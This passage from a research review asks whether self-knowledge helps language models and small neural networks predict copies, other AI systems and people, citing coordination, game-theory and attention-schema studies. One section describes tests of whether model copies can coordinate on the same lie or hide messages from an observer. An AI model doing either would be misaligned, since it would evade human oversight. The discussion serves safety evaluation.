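Finally, the game covers only knowledge and belief, and Ackerman leaves open whether the results extend to desires, intentions or emotions. This matters for Humphrey's argument, which was largely about states such as hunger, awe and jealousy. An observer can often tell what someone knows from who was in the room and when, but it is harder to tell from such a record what someone wants or fears, and introspection would be most likely to help there.

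## Predicting copies, other AI systems and people

If a model predicts another agent by working out what it would do itself, its accuracy depends on how well it predicts itself and on how often the other agent acts as it would. Suppose the other agent has to choose between two options. Call the probability that the model predicts its own choice correctly s, and the probability that the two agents choose alike a. The model's prediction is right if it is right about itself and the other agent agrees with it. It is also right, by luck, if it is wrong about itself and the other agent disagrees with it. As long as its mistakes about itself are equally common whether or not the two agents agree, its accuracy is

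s·a + (1 − s)(1 − a).

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| How often the two agents agree | Accuracy if the model predicts itself 70% of the time | Accuracy if it predicts itself 90% of the time | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (almost a perfect copy) | 69.2% | 88.4% | 19.2 |
| 80% | 62% | 74% | 12 |
| 60% | 54% | 58% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 46% | 42% | −4 |

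Each extra point of self-knowledge adds 2a − 1 points of accuracy in predicting another agent, where a is the rate at which the two agents agree. Self-access should therefore help most with copies and least with agents that behave quite differently. If the two agents disagree more often than they agree, better self-knowledge makes the predictions worse, unless the model knows they differ and predicts the opposite.

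Self-prediction also has to be more accurate than other ways of predicting the other agent. Suppose an outsider who has studied that agent's record predicts 75% of its choices correctly. A model that predicts 90% of its own choices correctly would do better than the outsider, using those self-predictions, only if it made the same choice as the other agent more than about 81% of the time.

The calculation doesn't separate introspection from simulation, since s is 100% for a model that just gives its own answer. The formula also probably understates the model's accuracy somewhat, because a model's own choice is likely hardest for it to predict when two options are nearly tied, and other agents are more likely to differ from it on those questions too.

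### Copies that try to match

Even exact copies may give different answers unless the temperature is zero. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, two copies give the same answer only 52% of the time, and no prediction of a copy's answer can be right more than 60% of the time.

Self-knowledge is more useful when two copies are trying to give the same answer. Suppose a model picks one option 50% of the time, another 30% and a third 20%. Two copies that pick independently will match 38% of the time. If each knows which option it favors and expects the other to choose it, they can match every time. So one sign of self-knowledge would be that copies match much more often when they try to coordinate than when they simply pick an option.

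In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options for one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In one condition, the model picked an option. In another, it scored only if it chose the same option as its partner, "another LLM" that it could not communicate with.

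The researchers took the probability that two randomly drawn answers match and multiplied it by the number of options. Random answers therefore score about 1, and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinating | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
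| Nottingham, coordinating | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When people tried to coordinate, their scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while the models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29. The models matched one another fairly well when they tried to, and nearly as well when they didn't. In a third condition, the models guessed what another model would choose, but the score again measured how often the guesses matched one another, not how often the guesses were right.

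Most of this success seems to come from options that stand out to every model, which economists call focal points. For example, one question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When the researchers added advice to choose something entirely different from the other options, the models mostly settled on Ontario, the only one outside the United States. With this advice, trying to coordinate made the models' choices harder to match, lowering their score from 4.96 when merely picking to 2.86.

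More reasoning did not help either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option listed, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

Groups of models from the same family coordinated much better than mixed groups because their answers varied less. This is another similarity effect, and it requires no self-knowledge.

These results are only weak evidence that the models lack self-knowledge. Each model score in the table pools two or three closely related models, and the prompt did not identify the partner as a copy. A model might know its own habits but not rely on them with an unknown partner. A better test would be to tell a model that its partner is an exact copy and check whether the two then match more often than when they pick without trying to match. The limited evidence on trained self-knowledge is discouraging, since Binder and colleagues'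 self-prediction training did not make copies good at coordinating.

### Playing for points against "yourself"

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models that they were playing against themselves. They used a public goods game, in which two players each receive 10 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly, so each point a player contributes gives each player 0.8 points.

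A selfish player who treats the partner's choice as fixed does best in any one round by contributing nothing. But if the partner is a copy that always makes the same choice, contributing C points leaves each player with 10 − C + 1.6C = 10 + 0.6C points. Each player gets 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if both contribute nothing. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives a selfish player a good reason to contribute, but the argument for contributing works only if the player expects the copy to make the same choice.

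In the first experiment, GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B, in 20-round games. The researchers told each model either that its partner was "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing against itself. When both players had instructions to maximize their own payoff, the false claim raised average contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points according to the paper's table of differences, although a sentence in the text describes a decrease. When both had instructions to put collective welfare first, the claim lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

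If players reasoned that a copy would do the same as they did, we would expect the increase among selfish players but not the decrease among cooperative ones. The researchers also repeated the rules and the partner's name in every round, which may have made the models suspicious. In one game, Sonnet 4 complained of the "SEVENTH reminder".

For the second experiment, Long and Teplica rephrased the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning. The differences shrank to at most 1.3 points. With selfish instructions for both players, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 now contributed slightly more when told they were playing a copy of themselves, while Llama and Qwen contributed slightly less.

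Only the third experiment used real copies, with each model playing three others like itself. Like the first two, it measured what models contributed, not what they expected their partners to contribute. A model might contribute more because it expects a copy to do the same, or because seeing its own name makes cooperation seem appropriate. To test whether models can predict their partners' behavior, the researchers would have to ask each model to forecast its partners' contributions and compare the forecasts with the actual contributions.

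### What models expect of other AI systems

A guessing game comes closer to measuring expectations. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, with an average of 50, should say 33. A player who expects everyone else to say 33 should say 22, and so on. If everyone guesses 0, nobody has a reason to change their guess, so this is the game's Nash equilibrium. In experiments, people most often guess between about 22 and 33.

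Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play this game 50 times against each of three kinds of imaginary opponent, described in the prompt as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI opponents than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, showed no clear difference or an odd pattern. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite typically guessed 15 against humans, 3 against other AI models and 15 against models like itself.

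Kim counts the 21 models as self-aware and concludes that they consider themselves the most rational players, followed by other AI systems and then humans. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AI systems is weak. Twenty of the 21 guessed lower on average when their opponents were "like you", but the typical guess fell by only about one point. To count as self-aware, a model mainly had to treat AI opponents differently from human ones, which requires no self-knowledge.

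The different guesses show that the models hold different beliefs about different opponents. But the opponents were imaginary, so there was no real group average to determine who had won, and the guesses can't show whether those beliefs are accurate.

Kim's figures allow a rough check. If all 28 models had played one another, each making its average guess against "other AI models", the overall average would have been 8.6 and the best guess about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose median guess was 5, would have come much closer than the thirteen models with a median of 0, twelve of which Kim credits with "strategic mastery". Leaving out the seven models that didn't clearly distinguish their opponents lowers the best guess to about 3.3, which is still closer to 5 than to 0. By this measure, many of the models expected other AI systems to play more rationally than those systems do.

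The models guessed more sensibly against people. They chose 20, which is the best reply if people guess 30 on average. But they probably didn't arrive at 20 by introspection. Most of them typically guessed 0 against models like themselves, so if they had assumed that people play the same way, they would have guessed close to 0 against people too. They must have used information about people, which could have come from three decades of published experiments with this game. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's view that models answer questions about AI systems, including themselves, from a general theory of AI assistants.

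### How people gamble

People differ from language models in ways that make a model's own choices a poor guide to what people will choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 choices between gambles, each faced by at least 15 people. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so a 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6. A player who is rational in the sense of maximizing expected value would prefer that gamble to a certain $5, but many people would take the $5.

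The researchers asked models to predict what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice that had the higher expected value, but at 0.61 with people's actual choices. People's choices correlated with the higher expected value at 0.48. When asked what "you" would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that correlated with expected value at 0.90. So it followed nearly the same rule when it chose for itself as when it predicted people.

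Reasoning did little to make the predictions more accurate. For GPT-4 Turbo, it raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64 but also increased the average squared error.

The model may be simulating people, or it may have learned a mistaken theory of them. Two further results favor the second explanation. Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer what people liked from what they had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, and people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to those that humans make. A model that could only attribute its own choices to others would have made the same predictions for monkeys as for people.

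The models in this study date from 2024. Newer ones may resemble people even less, since *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that, across several model families, models that reason before answering choose more rationally than those that don't.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the color of the box that hides a coin. When the split was six to four, people often bet around a quarter of the maximum, and they bet a good deal more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet about 90% of the maximum whatever the odds. If either model had predicted people's bets from its own, its predictions would have been furthest off when the split was closest to even.

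### Whether a model's own choices leak into its predictions

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested four models for this effect, using stories from the original experiments with people. In one story, a class votes on whether to write papers individually or in groups. The researchers had each model play 40 fictional students, but the models' choices barely varied. GPT-4 chose to write individually for all 40. The researchers therefore assigned each model a choice, told the model it had made that choice, and asked how many people would agree. In three of the four stories, each model's estimate depended on the assigned choice.

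This shows that models use a choice attributed to them when they estimate what others would do. It doesn't involve self-knowledge, because the choice was in the prompt. It also isn't necessarily a mistake, because anyone who knows little about a group can reasonably treat one member's choice as weak evidence about the rest.

The uniform answers are a separate problem, because even a model that could predict its own answer perfectly would have little information about how a varied group of people would answer. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic studies, including the one on false consensus, with ten newer models as participants. The models reproduced the human results only partly and inconsistently. Their answers tended to gather at two extremes, while people's clustered around the middle, and larger models were not reliably better.

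Exam questions are a better way to test whether a model's own abilities affect its predictions about people, because researchers can check which questions the model itself gets wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to estimate how hard questions from four exams were for students. The exams covered medicine, English reading, and the verbal and math parts of the SAT, and each question's difficulty was already known from test-takers' results. The models' estimates correlated with the real difficulty at only 0.28 on average. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 scored 0.34. The advanced models generally overestimated how well students would do.

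For most models, estimates of how difficult a question would be for students depended little on whether the model itself got the question right. A model that relied on its own experience would rate the questions it got wrong as harder than those it got right. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right, the probability that it did so averaged 0.56 across the models, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5 reached 0.67.

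The researchers describe this as a lack of introspection, but they asked about students' chances, not the models' own. A model that can predict its own failure on a question could sensibly leave that out of an estimate about someone else. The strongest models also made few mistakes, which makes any link hard to measure.

Knowing their own mistakes would not have helped the models much anyway. The correlation between how hard each question was for the 21 models as a group and how hard it was for students ranged from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.39 on SAT math, and GPT-4.1's ordinary estimates did better on all four exams. On the medical exam, more than nine in ten models correctly answered 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. As in the calculation with s and a, self-knowledge is of little use to a predictor that has trouble with different things from its target.

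A model's own ability might still make it too optimistic about students overall, without helping it predict which questions they will find hard. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) reports that models overestimate how often students answer correctly, perhaps because training mostly taught the models to produce correct answers. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 also tended to underestimate how hard questions were.

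Li, Chen and colleagues also told the models to act as weak, average or strong students. This usually changed a model's own exam accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the models did not convincingly imitate weaker students. No single role reliably improved the difficulty estimates, but averaging the estimates across roles raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, which the researchers attribute to errors canceling out.

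Researchers introduced perspective-taking prompts in 2023 to improve theory of mind. These prompts similarly instruct a model to simulate a character by working out what the character knows and then answering from that character's position. This can help the model make better use of the story, but it doesn't depend on access to the model's own states.

### What training as an assistant changes

A model's predictions may also match its choices because the model is copying people. In *Mimicry without understanding*, a 2026 study of decision bias, models read that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. That choice isn't evidence of which currency people prefer, since 28 is more than 26. ChatGPT-4o nevertheless inferred a preference every time, and the models then favored that currency in their own choices. To find out whether a model's choices influence its predictions,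 researchers would have to change the choices and check whether the predictions change with them.

Post-training comes close to such an experiment because it changes how a model behaves. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each pairing a base model, trained only to predict text, with an assistant from the same developer. They tested how well the probabilities each model gave to possible next words matched 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale describes products of varying quality, and a buyer decides whether to trust the description.

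The base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the assistant in 22. The assistants did better on games played only once (by about four to one), on choices between lotteries (by about two to one), and in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models expect people to behave as they should. This expectation works reasonably well for predicting simple decisions, but badly once people begin to repay favors and punish bad treatment.

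The assistants did no better when the researchers explicitly asked them to predict a human. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons with that wording and 101 of 106 with the standard one. An inability to set aside their own trained inclinations could explain the assistants' results, but post-training could also have changed what the models believe about people. The standard prompt put the model in the player's position, so its answer served as both a choice and a prediction, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from these results.

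The result is also weak evidence against the idea that self-access helps models predict people. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, post-training enabled Gemma and OLMo models to detect injected concepts. In Shapira and colleagues' games, post-training made models from the same two families worse at predicting people. The base model predicted better in 28 of 30 comparisons for Gemma and 16 of 19 for OLMo. But post-training changes much besides self-access, and detecting an injected concept is not the kind of self-knowledge that Humphrey thought would help.

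### Learning from people's choices

Models can become much better at predicting people by training on records of what people do. The best-known example is Centaur, from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments (*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, 2026). According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), it matched human behavior better than both the original Llama and existing psychological models, including on some tasks not in its training data.

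*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* repeated the training with fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion weights. Size did not limit how well they predicted behaviour in the kinds of experiment they had trained on, but larger models did better on new kinds. Even a small model can apparently learn how people behave in a familiar experiment if it sees enough examples.

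In the calculation, this training raises a rather than s. The original Llama would have to predict a person whose choices differ from its own. Centaur has learned to choose as people do, so it can predict a person's choice by making the choice itself, which requires no self-knowledge.

It is also unclear how much introspection helps people predict what others will do. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of health behavior, had human raters and language models predict how people in described situations would act. The models' predictions were about as useful as the raters', although the raters could draw on their own experience of being human. Some raters said they would have needed to know more about the people in the scenarios. The study suggests that both fell short because imagining what someone would do is different from doing it.

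Centaur resembles the behaviourist in Humphrey's story, but with far more data. Its success doesn't show that it has found the concepts, such as hunger, that Humphrey thought gave the introspector an advantage. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, points out that a model can predict choices from regularities in the data without identifying the preferences or habits of thought that produced them. The same pattern of gambles might come from a dislike of losses, limited attention or a simple rule of thumb, and these explanations can predict different choices when the situation changes.

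## Training a system to model itself and testing whether it models others better

The most direct way to test the inner-eye hypothesis is to improve a system's knowledge of itself and measure whether it then predicts others better. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with a language model. Several teams have trained models to report on themselves, but none seems to have then measured the models' theory of mind. The available evidence is a brief check on copies of one language model and a few experiments on much smaller networks.

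### Copies of a trained language model

After Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own answers, they tested whether it had also become better at coordinating with copies of itself. They saw such coordination as a possible danger because two copies questioned separately could tell the same lie if each could predict what the other would say.

Binder and colleagues used a test from OpenAI in which copies of a model have to choose the same option without communicating. The score is how often the copies match when they are prompted to coordinate, minus how often they match when they aren't. GPT-4o scored −0.05 before the training and 0 after it. The researchers noted the improvement but still considered 0 low, since it means the copies matched no more often when prompted to coordinate.

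Another OpenAI test measures whether a model can hide a message in its text that a copy of the model can read but an observer will miss. Over 4,000 samples, GPT-4o succeeded 1 percentage point more often after self-prediction training than after control training. Binder and colleagues dismissed this gain because two rounds of fine-tuning could easily differ by that much.

Self-knowledge should help a model most in predicting a copy of itself, so these results are weak evidence against the hypothesis. They are weak because GPT-4o had learned to answer direct questions about its replies, and neither test asked it to predict anything. To coordinate, it would have had to predict its copy's choice without being asked, and then choose accordingly. A model might be able to make that prediction and still not use it.

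In the closest recent work, Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve models' answers about themselves. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on one kind of question about itself, it often improved on other kinds too, though unevenly. They did not test whether the training also helped models understand other agents' beliefs or intentions.

### A model of one's own attention

Research on small networks has gone further, mostly because of a theory that resembles Humphrey's. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, much as it keeps a model of the body to control movement. In his theory, this model helps people control their attention, and they use the same machinery to infer what others are attending to. People mostly act on what they attend to, so knowing this should also help them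 predict what others will do.

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, built the idea into agents that learn to play simple games together. Each agent saw part of a two-dimensional world as a set of image patches, and an attention mechanism similar to a language model's determined how much each patch affected the agent's next move. In the design based on Graziano's theory, a second network with a memory of earlier moments learned to predict the attention mechanism's output and could switch off some of its attention scores. Four other designs left the second network out, put it before the attention mechanism, put it after, or ran the two side by side.

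In one game, the team lost a point for every ghost in its agents' view and another for each step. In the other, two agents shared a reward for cleaning a maze. The design based on the theory scored highest in both games, but Liu and colleagues called their results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

A higher reward doesn't show that the agents predicted one another better. An agent in the ghost game could help its team by moving away from the ghosts it saw, whatever its partners did. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that predicted its own attention but could not switch off any scores. It did worse than the full design, so part of the benefit probably came from controlling attention rather than modeling it.

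### Judging another network's attention

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the modeling of others more directly. They trained small networks to tell apart pictures of two kinds of object, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some also had a self-model adapted from Liu and colleagues' design and learned to predict their own attention scores as well as sort the pictures. The predictions had 5% of the weight in training.

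The researchers then recorded the attention scores of one network, the target, as it sorted pictures, and made a scrambled version of each recording. A second network, the judge, had to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones. The judge had learned to sort a different pair of picture types from the target. The researchers froze all but the judge's last two layers, trained those on 1,314 labelled recordings, and tested the judge on 146 new ones, where guessing would score 50%.

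| | Judge without a self-model | Judge with a self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Target without a self-model | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| Target with a self-model | 70.6% | 80.9% |

On average, accuracy was 6 points higher when the judge had a self-model and 22 points higher when the target had one. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.09 for the judge's self-model and 0.57 for the target's.

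Only the judge's improvement is relevant to the inner-eye hypothesis. It is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0018), but it was about 10 points when the target also had a self-model and only 2 when it didn't. We would expect this difference if self-knowledge helps most with similar agents, but similarity could also explain it without any self-knowledge.

The self-model also changed the judge's input. In networks with a self-model, the researchers recorded the attention scores after the self-model had switched some of them off. A recording with zeros in particular places may be easier to tell from a scrambled version, even if learning to predict attention contributed nothing. The comparison networks had no such switch. A better comparison would use networks that have the same parts, including the switch, but never learn to predict their own attention.

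Farrell and colleagues checked whether a self-model made networks better at learning any second task. They took networks trained to sort one pair of picture types, retrained them to sort another pair, and found no significant difference between those with and without a self-model (p = 0.46). But by their own estimate, the comparison had only an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, so it can't rule out a modest general benefit.

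Even a clean result would not have directly supported Humphrey's claim, because the judge learned to recognize whether a recording was intact and did not have to predict what the target would attend to next or how it would sort a picture.

### Coloring a picture together

In their third experiment, Farrell and colleagues had pairs of networks color in an image. Each network could see what both had colored on earlier turns, but not what its partner was about to choose. If the two colored n new pixels on a turn and both chose m of the same ones, each received a reward of

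0.5n / (1 + 1.7m).

Coloring 20 new pixels would therefore earn 10 points if the networks' choices didn't overlap, but only 3.7 if they shared one pixel. A network that could predict its partner's choices would do much better.

The average reward was 2.04 when both networks in a pair had a self-model, 1.91 when one did, and 1.76 when neither did. Overlap fell from 57.8 pixels per image with no self-model to 54.9 with one and 54.5 with two, so most of the reduction came with the first self-model.

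The mixed pairs suggest why. As training went on, the network without a self-model colored more and more pixels, while its partner, which had one, colored few. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the self-model made the network that had it easier to predict, so the other network could color more pixels without much risk of overlap. If the self-model had mainly helped a network predict others, we would expect the opposite pattern.

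This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure what either network predicted. A partner that colors few pixels is easy to avoid anyway. The two networks may instead have divided the work, with one doing most of the coloring and the other doing little.

### Predicting others and being predictable

A self-model could improve teamwork by making a system better at predicting its partners or easier for them to predict. Humphrey's hypothesis is about predicting others. The difference matters most among rivals, such as the gorillas he watched. An animal gains from predicting its rivals but, as Farrell and colleagues note, probably loses by being easy to predict.

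In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues found that self-modeling makes a network simpler, which may be why it also makes the network more predictable. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, sort small photographs into ten categories, or tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. Some networks also had to output the activations of one or more of their own layers. The researchers varied the weight of this extra task in training and ran each version ten times.

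The self-predicting networks were simpler on two measures. The weights in their last layer were more narrowly spread, with more of them close to zero. Their effective number of dimensions, estimated with the real log canonical threshold, was also lower. Emphasizing self-prediction more in training usually made the networks simpler still. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed about the same and rose slightly for film reviews. But when self-prediction was emphasized too much, the smallest of the digit networks failed to learn their main task.

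A network can do well at this kind of self-prediction without learning much about itself. The last layer receives the list of activations it has to predict, a, and outputs Wa + b, where W and b are learned weights. Training reduces the squared difference between this output and a. The network can bring the difference to zero if the last layer copies a, or if every activation shrinks to zero and the last layer predicts zero.

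A reader raised the second possibility in a comment on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers' post about the study, and suggested a comparison with networks penalized only for large activations. The researchers agreed this would be useful and said they would do it. They also reported that the last layer moves toward copying its input but never fully does so. Another reader suspected that self-prediction mainly uses up spare capacity, which would also keep a network simple.

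Premakumar and colleagues suggest that simpler networks should be easier for others to predict and so make better partners. They did not test this, since each network worked alone.

Something similar can happen in language models. Self-prediction training made Blandfort and Pawar's Llama model more typical and therefore easier to predict. Such a change could make a model a better partner even if the training didn't help it predict others.

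A model could also help others predict it by describing itself. Zeng and colleagues asked models how they might go wrong in each of 100 scenarios, then gave the answers to an AI auditor trying to provoke bad behavior. With the answers, the auditor provoked somewhat worse behavior from Llama and Qwen, and the difference was larger after the models had trained on questions about themselves. For GPT-OSS-20B, the training made the difference smaller. Most of these effects were within the margin of error, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim a clear benefit.

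### From small networks to language models

Later papers sometimes describe the small-network findings too strongly. Premakumar and colleagues wrote that an attention schema "greatly improves performance" when agents have to cooperate, but cited a study that described the advantage as marginal. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues treat the recent findings as showing that modeling one's own attention improves cooperation. The experiments suggest this, but they do not establish how much of the improvement comes from predicting partners better.

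Newer work has mostly extended the self-model itself. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) builds an attention schema into transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to help them manage their attention. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network learns to predict how changes to its parts will affect its functioning. This is closer to the causal self-knowledge Humphrey had in mind than copying activations, because it connects a network's inner workings to their effects.

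There are several reasons to doubt that the small-network results would carry over to predicting people with a language model. The judges in Farrell and colleagues' experiment had only some labelled recordings to learn from, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about people. The judges and targets also resembled each other far more than a language model resembles a person. The small networks learned to model themselves while they were learning their main task, but a language model would usually start much later, when its behaviour was well established.

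The results may be more relevant to language models that have to predict one another. Two copies of a model are at least as alike as two of Farrell and colleagues' networks, and text written before a model's release can't describe its behavior. Self-prediction also tends to simplify a network regardless of the text it was trained on. But Premakumar and colleagues acknowledge in their post that it is not yet clear whether the effect extends to larger models or groups of agents.

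*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes as a design principle that a machine with no evidence about another agent should use its own thinking to simulate that agent. This is sensible advice for a model that meets an unfamiliar AI system. But simulation doesn't require self-knowledge, so the success of such a design would not support the inner-eye hypothesis.

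### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would train copies of one open model in different ways, with the same amount of data and computation for each.

| Training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Questions about the model's own choices, with correct answers | To improve self-knowledge |
| The same questions, with answers taken from a different model | To control for practice with the questions |
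| Similar questions that the model can answer from examples in the prompt | To control for skill at the task itself |
| Questions about other agents' beliefs and choices | To test whether understanding others improves self-knowledge, as Carruthers would expect |

The questions about the model's own choices should concern preferences and rules that affect many decisions, not the letters in its answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a test by Laine and colleagues in which models did only marginally better than chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would follow, so they had plenty of room to improve.

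Before testing predictions about others, the researchers would have to confirm that the trained model knows its current behavior better than a capable outsider trained on the same data does. They should also check the copy trained on a different model's answers, because it might gain some self-knowledge too. Guo and colleagues found that a model trained on explanations of another model's behavior still described its own behavior better.

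The copies would then predict the choices of a fixed set of agents, selected before any training began. These should include the original model, a closely related model, a model from another developer, and people. Because every copy would predict the same unchanging targets, an improvement could not come from the targets becoming more predictable. To study predictability separately, the researchers could have one fixed predictor predict each trained copy.

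The copies should answer without a reasoning trace, and their accuracy should be compared with what they would score by attributing their own choices to the target. A more demanding test would make those choices useless as a guide, perhaps by using invented characters like Plunkett and colleagues' condo buyer Macbeth. Researchers could train a model to report accurately how heavily it weighs ceiling height, floor area and other attributes, then show it a few choices by a buyer whose weights were drawn at random. The model's own preferences would be no guide to this buyer's. But if it had learned from its own case that choices come from weighing attributes, it might need fewer examples to work out the buyer's weights. The number of examples needed is a natural measure because the introspector's advantage in Humphrey's account was faster learning.

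The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose training makes a model 15 points more accurate about its own choices between two options, and the model predicts others by predicting its own choice. By the formula in the previous section, its accuracy would rise by 9 points for an agent that agrees with it 80% of the time and by 3 points for one that agrees 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two copies, researchers would need about 480 questions per copy for a 9-point difference and about 4,400 for a 3-point difference. They would also have to repeat each kind of training several times, because separate runs of the same training can give different results.

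Some of the improvement might come from better formatting. Zeng and colleagues estimated that 62% of GPT-OSS-20B's improvement, 55% of Llama's and 12% of Qwen's came from giving more answers in a form the scoring program could read. Researchers should therefore also compare the copies using only readable answers.

If the copy with better self-knowledge predicted others better, the researchers could test whether disabling the components behind its self-reports removed the gain. If its self-knowledge was clearly better but it predicted even the original model no better than the control copies did, that would be strong evidence against the inner-eye hypothesis for this kind of model.
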